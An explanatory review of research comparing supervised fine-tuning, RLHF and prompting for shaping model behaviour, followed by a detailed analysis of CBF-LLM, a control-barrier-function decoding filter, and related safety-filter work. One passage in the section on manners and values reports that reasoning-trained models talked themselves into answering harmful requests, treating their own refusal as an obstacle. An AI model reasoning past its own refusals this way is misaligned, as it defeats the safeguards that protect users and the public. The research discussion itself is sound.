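| GPT-3 after SFT on FLAN, a set of public language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on T0, a similar set | 79% |

RLHF ranks first in these comparisons, followed by SFT, prompted GPT-3 and plain GPT-3. In the second and third rows, InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3 and SFT about equally often, with margins of error of two to four points, which suggests that the step from a good prompt to SFT was fairly small.

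The FLAN and T0 models were each trained on about a million examples, and both did worse than the SFT model, whose demonstrations covered only 13,000 prompts. The larger datasets evidently specified the wanted behaviour less well. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

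The methods used very different amounts of human work. Two researchers spent an hour each looking for good few-shot prompts. The SFT model was trained on the contractors' demonstrations. The RLHF model started from an SFT model, so it also benefited from the demonstrations, and it was then trained using comparisons on 33,000 more prompts. For each of those prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt and somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million in total.

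The preference comparisons collected for RLHF also helped the other two methods. Ouyang and colleagues used scores from the reward model, which was trained on those comparisons, to choose both the few-shot prompt and the final SFT model. A developer without comparisons would have needed another way to choose them.

When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, contractors also put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. The study is good evidence that training an SFT model further on a great many comparisons makes people like it more, but we can't tell from it whether spending the same money on demonstrations would have worked as well.

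### Better on new inputs, but less varied

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared RLHF with SFT on summarising and following instructions, using some test inputs that resembled the training data and others that didn't. The RLHF models did better on unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage was larger when the inputs were further from the training data. But their answers to any one prompt were much less varied.

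In the business plan example, RLHF reduces the variety of answers. If an SFT model fits eight demonstrations of A and two of B, two answers to the same request will differ 32% of the time. RLHF from that starting point, with β = 1, raises the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.92, and two answers then differ only 15% of the time. This does no harm if A suits everybody, but it is a loss for a user who prefers curt feedback or asks for ten different names for the business.

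### Information in the prompt and in the weights

In Lampinen and Chaudhry's 2025 experiments on what a model can infer from its data, prompting often generalised more flexibly than fine-tuning. The experiments used made-up terms so that the model couldn't already know the answers. For example, a dataset might state that a brill is heavier than a tove, and the test might ask which is lighter. A model usually gets this reversal right when the statement is in its prompt, but often gets it wrong after being fine-tuned on the statement, because training raises the probability of that sentence without necessarily raising the probability of statements that follow from it.

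Lampinen and Chaudhry found a partial remedy. They had a model draw inferences from the fine-tuning data in its prompt, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning set, which made fine-tuning generalise better. So a developer can sometimes use prompting to work out what the examples imply and fine-tuning to store the result.

The analogous question for specifying behaviour is whether a model shown candid feedback on business plans will also give candid feedback on poems. The analogy with invented facts is loose, because their consequences are definite, while those of a demonstration depend on what its author meant.

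### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known claim about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of their tasks, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse than before training. A navigation task gave a similar result. The model still needed some SFT before reinforcement learning, so that it would write answers in a form the automatic checker could read.

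One explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, or on-policy data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, call this the prevailing view. We can see the difference by writing out the average update each method makes. If g(a) is the change to the weights that makes answer a more likely, then

SFT: Σ E(a) × g(a)  and  REINFORCE: Σ P(a) × r(a) × g(a),

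where E is the demonstrators' distribution, P is the model's own and r is the reward. Suppose the model writes a certain answer once in a thousand attempts. If every demonstrator wrote that answer, SFT gives it a weight of 1. REINFORCE gives it 0.001 times its reward. SFT can therefore pull a model a long way towards text unlike its own, changing weights that its other abilities rely on.

Zhang and colleagues measure how unlike the model's own output a token is by adding the entropy of the model's predictions to the logarithm of the token's probability. Tokens the model generates score zero on average. The researchers train less on tokens with low scores, and report that their methods generalise better than DPO.

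If we treat each answer to the business plan as one token, the entropy of the base model's distribution is 1.28, and the scores are −1.02 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.36 for C and −0.33 for D. A, the answer the developer most wants, is therefore also the most foreign to the base model. Zhang and colleagues multiply a token's loss by its probability raised to the power exp(−score). This multiplier is 0.002 for a demonstration of A and 0.33 for one of B, so the model would keep its old abilities but learn very little kindness.

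Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal offer a related explanation in *RL's Razor* (2025). They argue that, of the many models that can do equally well on a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model in KL divergence. A smaller shift means less forgetting of old tasks.

Suppose a checker passes A and B and fails C and D. The closest distribution to the base model that always passes keeps A and B in their original ratio of 1 to 3, so their probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75. Its divergence from the base model is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. A model trained by SFT on eight As and two Bs also always passes, but its divergence is 1.58. The closest distribution still gives mostly curt answers, because the checker passes A and B alike.

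Another explanation, which Swamy and colleagues developed in 2025, is that a reward model has a simpler task to learn than a model that must imitate good answers directly, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. If so, reinforcement learning should lose much of its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

These explanations don't all concern the same outcome. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, note that many comparisons measure whether a model retains its old abilities, rather than whether it applies new ones elsewhere. The smaller-shift argument is mainly about retaining old abilities, while the card game tested whether models could apply new ones elsewhere.

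### The replies of 2026

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and on 12 other benchmarks in areas such as science and planning. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, generated eight answers per problem. In the usual comparison, SFT gets one correct answer per problem, so it trains on about an eighth as many answers.

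Hou and colleagues took answers for SFT from two sources. One was Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. The other was the Qwen2.5-7B model that they had already trained with reinforcement learning. They also mixed the two. These are the average scores on the 12 benchmarks outside mathematics:

| Training | Examples for SFT | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 43.8 |
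| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained and 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained and 10% Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 44.4 |

When the number of answers was matched, SFT did as well as reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues say that the 90/10 mixture did better, but its lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error if we treat the two scores as independent, and they didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture, 50/50, scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for reinforcement learning.

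The best SFT data came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. A developer who wanted to skip that stage would have had only Qwen3-14B's answers, and training Qwen2.5-7B on the full set of those still left it seven points behind. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence that SFT alone could have taught it.

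Two related benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for about 70% of the average gap between the model fine-tuned on 15,607 of Qwen3-14B's answers and the one trained with reinforcement learning. On the other ten benchmarks, the average gap is only 3 points. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%, yet the base model scored 9.2% and the fine-tuned model 1.1%. The most likely reason for such low scores is that the marking software couldn't read the format of many answers. Some of the fine-tuned model's apparent failure to generalise may therefore be a formatting problem.

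Hou and colleagues think the larger dataset helps because it contains rarer solution methods. They used another model to label the methods in each answer and found 138 in total. The RL-trained model's dataset covered 101 of them with one answer per problem and 132 with eight. When the researchers removed the rare methods from the data, the number of times the fine-tuned model used them correctly on MMLU-Pro fell from 108 to 40.

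Ren and colleagues instead attribute the weak transfer to other subjects to short training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics but hardly at all in other subjects, as earlier work had found. They kept training for eight passes. Scores outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. By the end, the score on a coding test had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, and the score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%.

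The results also depended on the quality of the demonstrations and the size of the model. The coding score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% when the demonstrations were short human-written solutions to the same problems, some of them missing steps. A version of the model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every benchmark.

The two studies seem to disagree about repetition. Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes through 2,500 examples than from one pass through 20,000. Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller dataset did worse than training once on a larger one. But Hou and colleagues used up to 138,000 examples, and Ren and colleagues got their best results by repeating the full 20,000. Perhaps a model needs to see a few thousand long solutions several times before a lack of variety limits what it learns.

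Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO from the same base model, on the same problems and for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, while the results for instruction following and other general abilities were mixed. The researchers don't claim SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computing power and GRPO is sensitive to how the developer sets up the reward.

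The distinction between the two methods looks rather thin in another study, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, in which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to give shorter answers. They simplified GRPO by dropping the KL penalty and part of the reward scaling. Answers that were correct and short enough got a reward of 1, and the rest got 0. These changes reduce GRPO to SFT on the model's own answers that earned a reward of 1. The method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

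So the slogan compares two methods that differ in several ways at once. The model may learn from its own answers or someone else's, from a few answers or many, and from good ones alone or good and bad together. On this evidence, the source and number of answers explain much of the difference that people had attributed to the algorithm.

### How much of this applies to manners and values?

Nearly all the evidence from the dispute concerns problems with checkable answers. Manners and values differ in ways that affect the results.

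Hou and colleagues' matched dataset is the clearest case. Of its 138,264 answers, 98,641 had the wrong final result, and including them helped. Qwen3-32B, which the researchers used to check a sample, rated the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem can still contain plenty of sound algebra, but flattering feedback on a business plan has no comparable sound part, because the tone the developer wants to remove is present throughout.

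Zhao and colleagues dropped the KL penalty because a program can check correctness and length. They accept that the penalty matters when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, as rewards for manners nearly always do.

Training that improves a model's reasoning can also make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Ren and colleagues found this effect after training models on long mathematical reasoning, although the training data contained only mathematics. The effect was much smaller when the reasoning was removed and the final solutions were kept. After training with the reasoning, 67% of responses contained signs of the model persuading itself to comply, for example by deciding that a request was "for educational purposes", compared with 31% after training without the reasoning and 6% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through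 obstacles and treated its own refusal as another one.

Qwen3-14B did better on mathematics, coding and science when its training data included the long reasoning, but better on two tests of instruction following and answer quality when the reasoning was left out. A developer who chose between the two datasets by reasoning scores would have chosen the one that gave worse results on those two tests.

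Kirk and colleagues' work on summaries and instructions and Ouyang and colleagues' human judgements come closer to measuring manners. Both favour adding RLHF to SFT, at least for quality. But in Ouyang and colleagues' study, the RLHF models were trained on extra human data. A matched test would give contractors equal time to write demonstrations or compare answers, then ask new people to judge the tone of the resulting models. None of the studies here did that, so comparisons are plausibly better than demonstrations for specifying manners, but these studies haven't measured that advantage.

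### Self-distillation: a prompted model teaches an unprompted one

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues combine prompting with training the model's weights, so that a behaviour brought out by demonstrations continues after the developer removes them from the prompt.

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the question and a demonstration, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities at each token closer to the teacher's. The student therefore learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but it needs no reward model and gets a signal at every token. They report that the student learned new tasks better than a model trained with SFT, and forgot less.

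This resembles DAgger, except that a prompted copy of the model replaces the human expert, so contractors don't have to continue the student's half-finished answers.

In the three-speaker example, three curt demonstrations in the prompt raised A from 0.10 to 0.36. Self-distillation trains a student to match this prompted teacher, and the student keeps A at 0.36 with no demonstrations in its own prompt. Ordinary SFT on the same three answers would reward only curtness.

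Askell and colleagues had tried an earlier form, context distillation, in 2021. They fine-tuned an unprompted model to make the same predictions as one that had the 14 conversations in its prompt, using ordinary text rather than the fine-tuned model's own answers. They use a list of numbers to show how this differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. If the numbers from 1 to 63 are in its prompt, a model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list instead teaches the model that such lists are common, but doesn't make it start its next text with 64. On several tests the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. Contractors preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something.

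Zhang and colleagues are more skeptical of self-distillation. They describe a version in which the model sees the correct answer and rewrites it in its own style, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten text. They found that this text may look like the model's own writing to a person but differs from it statistically. Their objection applies less directly when the student writes the answers, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' version.

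Their alternative, hinted decoding, blends the two sets of probabilities as the answer is generated. The teacher mostly determines the next token when it is confident, and the unprompted model has more influence when the teacher is uncertain, which tends to be where style varies. This suits mathematics, where the tokens the teacher is confident about usually carry the content. It would suit feedback on a business plan less well, because there the developer wants to change the style, which hinted decoding would tend to leave to the unprompted model.

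Self-distillation also has the same limits as prompting. A student that matches the three-speaker teacher can't exceed the teacher's ceiling of 0.40 for A. And once the student has learned from a bad demonstration in the teacher's prompt, deleting the demonstration no longer undoes its effect.

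## How does a classifier-defined safe set take the place of a dataset?

Supervised fine-tuning, prompting and RLHF can make an unwanted answer very unlikely, but they don't rule it out. In 2024, Miyaoka and Inoue proposed a filter called CBF-LLM. CBF stands for control barrier function, a tool that engineers developed to keep cars and robots from crashing. Before the software draws each token, the filter removes candidates that would lower a classifier's score for the text too far. The developer doesn't have to supply any example answers if a classifier can already tell good texts from bad ones.

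### Keeping a car at a safe distance

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine by its state, such as a car's position and speed, and its next action, such as braking. The engineer chooses a safe set S of states and a constraint function h, which is negative only outside S. The car is safe as long as h never falls below zero.

A filter could wait until h reached zero and then brake, but a fast car might not slow down in time. A control barrier function limits how quickly h can fall:

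dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Far inside S, h can fall quickly. Near the edge it can fall only slowly, and at the edge it can't fall at all. The safety filter lets the driver's action through if it meets this condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest action that does.

One of Ames and colleagues' examples is adaptive cruise control, with h = D − τv. D is the distance to the car in front, v is the speed of the car behind, and τ is the minimum time gap between them. Suppose τ is 2 seconds, our car is doing 20 metres per second, the car in front is doing 14, and α(h) is 0.5h. The distance shrinks by 6 metres every second, and any acceleration makes h fall faster still. The filter therefore limits acceleration as follows:

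| Distance | h | Fastest h can fall, per second | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | 20 | +7 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 | 5 | −0.5 m/s² |
| 42 m | 2 | 1 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 0 | −3 m/s² |

A driver who wants to hold a steady speed notices nothing at 80 metres, slight braking at 50 and firm braking at 40.

The function h counts as a control barrier function only if every state has an available action that meets the condition. If this car could brake at only 2 m/s², no action would meet the condition at 42 metres, even though the car would still be inside S. Ames and colleagues deal with this problem by shrinking the safe set. They choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and define h as the lowest safety score the car would reach while carrying it out. States from which the manoeuvre would fail then lie outside the safe set.

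### From positions to texts

In CBF-LLM, the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and adding a token produces the next state. Predicting where a car will be in a second requires a model of the car, but the text after any given token is known exactly. The filter can therefore append each candidate token and score the result.

Miyaoka and Inoue build h from a publicly available sentiment classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa. It gives every text a negative, a neutral and a positive score, which add up to 1, and

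h(x) = positive score − the larger of the other two scores.

A text that scores 0.7 for positive, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for negative has an h of 0.5. The safe set contains the texts whose highest score is for positive. Neutral texts fall outside it, so a sentence such as "The meeting is at three" would probably be unacceptable.

Text grows in steps, so the limit on how fast h can fall becomes a limit on its fall per token. CBF-LLM adapts a rule for machines that move in steps from Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*. A token t can follow the text x only if

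h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γ h(x),

where x ⊕ t is the text with the token added and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses. This is the notation of the 2025 version of CBF-LLM. The 2024 version uses α = 1 − γ, and Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath use γ for that same quantity, so a strict setting in one paper looks like a mild one in another.

The guarantee follows in a couple of lines. If the text starts at h(x₀), then after one token h is at least γh(x₀), after two it is at least γ × γh(x₀), and after k tokens

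h(xₖ) ≥ γᵏ h(x₀).

If h(x₀) is zero or positive, the right-hand side can't be negative, so the text never leaves S.

This lower bound shrinks quickly. Starting from 0.6, it falls to 0.006 after five tokens with γ = 0.4, and to below 0.001 after thirty even with γ = 0.8. For an answer of ordinary length, the guarantee is therefore little stronger than h ≥ 0. However, γ also limits sudden drops in h, which Miyaoka and Inoue hope will exclude tokens that "give the conversation a dubious tone" before the text becomes unacceptable.

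### One step of the filter

Suppose the current text has h = 0.6 and the model has four candidates for the next token. The filter rejects those that break the rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1:

| Token | h after adding it | Base model | γ = 0 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.40 | rejected |
| X | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | rejected |
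| Y | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.44 | rejected | rejected |
| Z | −0.2 | 0.1 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Lowest h allowed | | | 0 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

With γ = 0, the filter is a plain blocklist that rejects a token only if it would take the text out of S. With γ = 0.4, it also rejects Y, the model's most probable token, because h would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 in one step. With γ = 1, it rejects any token that would lower h, which rules out all four.

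The inequality in Equation 11 of the 2024 version is reversed. Taken literally, it would pass Y and Z and reject W and X at γ = 0.4. The paper's algorithm has the correct sign, and the results make sense only if the experiments used that sign.

A real vocabulary is too large to score in full at every step, so the algorithm tries tokens from most to least likely, appending each one to the text so far and scoring the result, until 30 pass. It then rescales the probabilities of those 30 and samples one.

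For the business plan, the choice of classifier would matter more than γ. If we treat each of the four answers as a single token, a classifier that accepted A (candid and kind) and B (curt) would give A a probability of 0.25 and B 0.75. A sentiment classifier would more likely accept the two friendly answers, A and C (flattering). That would give A a probability of 0.20 and C 0.80, twice C's original probability.

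### Why this is the smallest possible change

Miyaoka and Inoue prove that rejecting tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model's own among all distributions that obey the rule.

Let A be the set of permitted tokens and P(A) their total probability under the base model. The filter's output is Q*(t) = P(t)/P(A) for each permitted token. Now take any other distribution Q that uses only permitted tokens. Since P(t) = P(A) × Q*(t),

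D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(t) ln[ Q(t) / (P(A) Q*(t)) ] = D(Q ‖ Q*) − ln P(A).

The last term doesn't depend on Q. The divergence D(Q ‖ Q*) is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at Q*. Miyaoka and Inoue reach the same result with calculus by showing that at the minimum the ratio Q(t)/P(t) must be the same for every permitted token.

The smallest possible change is therefore −ln P(A). In the example, the permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.9 for γ = 0, which gives 0.11, and 0.5 for γ = 0.4, which gives 0.69. For γ = 0.4, splitting the probability evenly between W and X would make the change slightly larger, at 0.71.

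This is the limiting case of the RLHF formula in which the reward is zero for every permitted token and minus infinity for the rest, so the penalty strength β makes no difference.

The proof covers a filter that keeps every permitted token, but the algorithm keeps only the 30 most likely, which changes the distribution a little more. The proof also applies to only one token at a time, and making the smallest change at each token doesn't generally produce the smallest change over whole answers.

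Miyaoka and Inoue mention a softer version in which the chosen token has to obey the rule only with some probability δ. With γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, the smallest change gives W 0.36, X 0.54, Y 0.08 and Z 0.02, and the KL divergence falls from 0.69 to 0.37. But over 30 such steps, the chance that at least one token breaks the rule is 96%.

### The first experiment

In 2024, Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They used a single opening, "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but", and generated 100 samples of up to 30 new tokens. They then counted how many tokens each filter had rejected per text, on average:

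| Filter | Rejected tokens per text |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| γ = 0 (blocklist) | 209.79 |
| γ = 0.2 | 137.90 |
| γ = 0.7 | 161.59 |

According to the paper, the control barrier function achieves the goal with fewer interventions than a blocklist. For any given text inside S, a higher γ can only add to the rejected tokens, so the filters must have led to different texts. The blocklist often let h drift close to zero, where even a slightly gloomy token takes the text out of S. The stricter filters kept the text further inside S, where fewer of the likely tokens broke the rule. The paper's plots of h fit this explanation. With the blocklist, h clustered around two values, as it did with no filter, while with γ = 0.7 it clustered around a single value.

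The number of rejected tokens is a crude measure of interference, because a token with a probability of 0.0001 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.4. KL divergence would have been the natural measure, since the 2025 version proves that the filter minimises it, but neither version reports it for the experiments.

Miyaoka and Inoue describe all the filtered texts as positive, but one of the blocklist's examples includes a line to the aspiring researcher that few readers would call encouraging: "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." The classifier must have scored that text at zero or above, or the filter would have stopped it.

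### The second experiment

The 2025 version uses the same language model and classifier but a better test. Miyaoka and Inoue took 50 five-token openings from Reddit posts. They chose openings that the classifier scored as positive but that the unfiltered model had continued in a way the classifier scored as negative. GPT-5-mini, which had no part in the filter, then graded the texts for naturalness and positiveness, and the paper rescales these grades to run from 0 to 1.

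| Filter | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

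The filter kept h positive, as the theory guarantees. But the independent judge's positiveness score rose only from 0.242 to between 0.350 and 0.385 for every γ up to 0.8. Even this improvement is probably larger than it would be on ordinary openings, because Miyaoka and Inoue chose openings where the unfiltered model had already gone wrong.

The gap may arise because the judge and the classifier measure different things. The judge is instructed to consider how many positive words a text contains and to compare it with other texts. A text that the classifier only just counts as positive could therefore deserve a low mark from the judge. With γ = 0, for example, the opening "I agree with you on" led to a remark about having seen far too many 3D games and hoping that the next one "will be an option". This remark is hardly negative, but it contains little that is positive.

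The classifier may also have been wrong. Its developers trained it to score whole texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones. Miyaoka and Inoue warn that it may judge "It is a nice day." accurately but not "It is a". The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the judge didn't grade whether the texts were positive, neutral or negative, as the classifier does.

With γ = 1 the judge's score did rise a lot, to 0.660, but the text got worse. The same opening now ended in a string of hashtags, "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa", which can keep a sentiment score from falling. The filter rejected about 350 tokens for every one used, and generation took almost five times as long as with no filter.

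The earlier finding about fewer interventions doesn't hold at every γ. There were fewer rejections than the blocklist's 368 at γ = 0.2 and 0.6, but more at 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Apart from the blocklist, the only setting both papers tested is γ = 0.2, where the reduction was 34% in the first experiment and 19% in the second. Miyaoka and Inoue give no margins of error, and with 50 openings the differences between neighbouring values of γ may be due to chance.

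The 2025 version states that γ = 1 is equivalent to the blocklist, but by its own formula the blocklist is γ = 0, as the 2024 version correctly states. A reader who relied on the 2025 statement would compare the other filters with 10,500 rejections instead of 368 and conclude that they all interfere far less than a blocklist does.

The blocklist does about as well on the other measures too. Its positiveness score is higher than those for γ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and only γ = 0.4 gives more natural text. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from keeping the text in S, which requires a classifier but no control theory.

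### What the filter costs in time

For γ up to 0.8, the filter added 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per token, an increase of about 20%. Scoring candidates takes just as long when the language model is faster, so the relative slowdown would be greater for a faster model. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that combining a classifier of finished text with constrained decoding can slow generation substantially. It instead applies a small classifier to the language model's internal state, which the model has to compute anyway.

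### Looking several tokens ahead

A filter that checks the text after every token can reject a text that would have turned out well. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which the one-token filter might stop at "clumsy". Their second algorithm therefore tests blocks of H tokens. The unfiltered model generates candidate blocks, and the filter keeps a block if h for the text with that block added is at least γ times its current value. Once K blocks have passed, the algorithm picks one, favouring those with higher probability under the model.

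They compared this with blockwise best-of-K, a method from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). It samples K blocks, scores each one and keeps the best, without requiring any minimum score. Both methods used blocks of three tokens, and the filter used γ = 0.2:

| K | Non-positive texts: filter | Non-positive texts: best-of-K | Naturalness: filter | Naturalness: best-of-K | Seconds per token: filter | Seconds per token: best-of-K |
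|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 0.722 | 0.592 | 0.157 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 0.718 | 0.695 | 0.333 | 0.655 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.727 | 0.701 | 0.419 | 1.05 |

The filter is more reliable at K = 2 because it keeps sampling until two blocks pass, whereas best-of-K keeps the less bad block when both are bad. With four or five blocks to choose from, best-of-K almost always has a good one, and the filter's advantage nearly disappears.

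The filter's text was more natural than best-of-K's at every K. One reason may be that best-of-K always takes the most positive block, which pushes the text in much the same direction as γ = 1 did. Another is that the filter's algorithm counts the model's probabilities twice, once when the model writes the blocks and again when the software picks among them. If one permitted block is twice as likely as another, it turns up about twice as often among the candidates, and each copy has twice the chance of being picked, so with many candidates it is chosen four times as often. This favours ordinary phrasing, as a lower temperature would, and it means the proof about the smallest change doesn't apply to this version.

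Two results in the table are hard to explain. First, the filter took about half as long as best-of-K, even though it needs at least K blocks at each step and best-of-K needs exactly K. The most likely reason is a difference in how the researchers programmed the two methods. Second, naturalness is about twice as high as in the one-token experiment, where even the unfiltered model scored only 0.375, although the paper reports the same language model, openings and grading method for both. The scores are therefore best compared only within each experiment.

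Three tokens are also probably too few for the problem that motivated the method. A block that starts with "clumsy" would end at about the word "but", before anything positive had appeared. Longer blocks would help, but the rule applies only at the end of a block, so the text could also stay outside S for longer.

### When the guarantee holds

The text must start inside S. The starting text includes the prompt, so a user who opens with a complaint could put it outside S before the model has written anything. If h starts at −0.5 and γ = 0.4, the first token has to raise h to at least −0.2 and the second to at least −0.08, so the text approaches the edge of S but need never cross it. With γ = 0, the first token would have to bring the text back into S, while with γ = 1, h could stay at −0.5 indefinitely. A lower γ is therefore stricter outside S, the reverse of its effect inside. The second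 experiment doesn't test this, because all 50 openings started inside S.

The guarantee also requires enough permitted tokens at every step. The algorithm's loop ends only when it has found 30, and it has no step for handling fewer. In the four-token example with γ = 1, it would run out of tokens to check. A developer could end the text at that point, but Miyaoka and Inoue introduced the filter partly to avoid stopping the model in mid-sentence. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath describe the same trade-off for robots, where a stricter rule keeps the robot further from obstacles but makes it more likely to have no permitted move.

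Miyaoka and Inoue don't prove that their sentiment classifier meets the condition that some available action must always satisfy the rule. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* describes such a proof for a different design, in which the controller adjusts one extra token in front of the text. Under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier in this design is a control barrier function for almost every setting of the model's weights. Singh, Singh and colleagues build on a design of this kind in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026). They point out that "almost every" applies to each state separately. A developer would still have to check the weights of the particular model. They add that their guarantees concern a simplified mathematical model of a transformer and the classifier's score, not the behaviour of a deployed language model.

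Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to h. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method's guarantee extends to the property the developer cares about only if the learned classifier captures that property. For example, the remark about tiny work was discouraging even though it satisfied the rule at every token.

### Leaving a margin, or looking further ahead

Singh and colleagues object that existing filters of this type let a text come as close as it likes to the edge of S, where a small error in the classifier is enough to make it unacceptable. Their filter keeps h above a fixed margin ε. A simple way to do something similar with CBF-LLM would be to require

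h(x ⊕ t) − ε ≥ γ (h(x) − ε),

which keeps h at or above ε for as long as the text started there. In the example with γ = 0.4, a margin of 0.2 would raise the lowest allowed h from 0.24 to 0.36, and only W would pass.

A margin protects against classifier errors smaller than itself. Singh and colleagues rely on this when they replace a classifier with a smoother approximation that works with their mathematics. If the approximation's score never differs from the original classifier's by more than η, a margin larger than η keeps the text acceptable to the original. No one can set such a limit on the difference between a sentiment score and a reader's judgement, so a margin would help with small errors but not with texts that the classifier gets completely wrong. Singh and colleagues have tested their filter only in simulations on a small transformer.

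Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, make a different criticism: CBF-LLM and similar methods either react too late or use too limited a description of the state, and they cannot detect early that a text is heading towards unsafe content. The charge of reacting too late is a little unfair to CBF-LLM, which rejects a bad token before it appears. But the filter looks only one token or one block ahead, so it can allow a series of individually acceptable tokens that lead to a point where every likely continuation is bad.

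Karnik and Bansal's alternative trains a network to predict, from the model's internal state, the lowest safety score the text will reach if nothing intervenes. When the predicted score is too low, the system adjusts the internal state to raise it. This resembles Ames and colleagues' remedy for weak brakes, which also rates a state by the worst point that lies ahead. Karnik and Bansal report that their system gave earlier and more accurate warnings than two other methods on five open models, but they didn't compare it with CBF-LLM. They also measured safety with the same classifier that defined it in training, so their results have the same weakness as a finding that CBF-LLM keeps h positive.

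### Changing the specification without retraining

The filter changes no weights, but it does need the model's probabilities, which rules out services that return only finished text.

Miyaoka and Inoue think the main advantage of CBF-LLM is that a developer can easily change the specification. If an RLHF model's training data turn out to contain a serious fault, removing their influence from the weights is difficult, and the developer may have to suspend the service. With CBF-LLM, the developer can switch off the filter and keep the service running while repairing the classifier. That works only if the unfiltered model is fit to use by itself, so it would hardly be an option for a filter meant to block dangerous text.

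They also suggest adding filters one at a time. A developer with a positivity filter who later wants text that children can follow could add a readability filter without changing the first. Each token would then have to pass both, so each added filter leaves fewer tokens to choose from. In the four-token example with γ = 0, the positivity filter passes W, X and Y, which have a total probability of 0.9. If the readability filter rejected W and Y, the model would have to write X every time, and the KL divergence from the base model would rise from 0.11 to 1.20.

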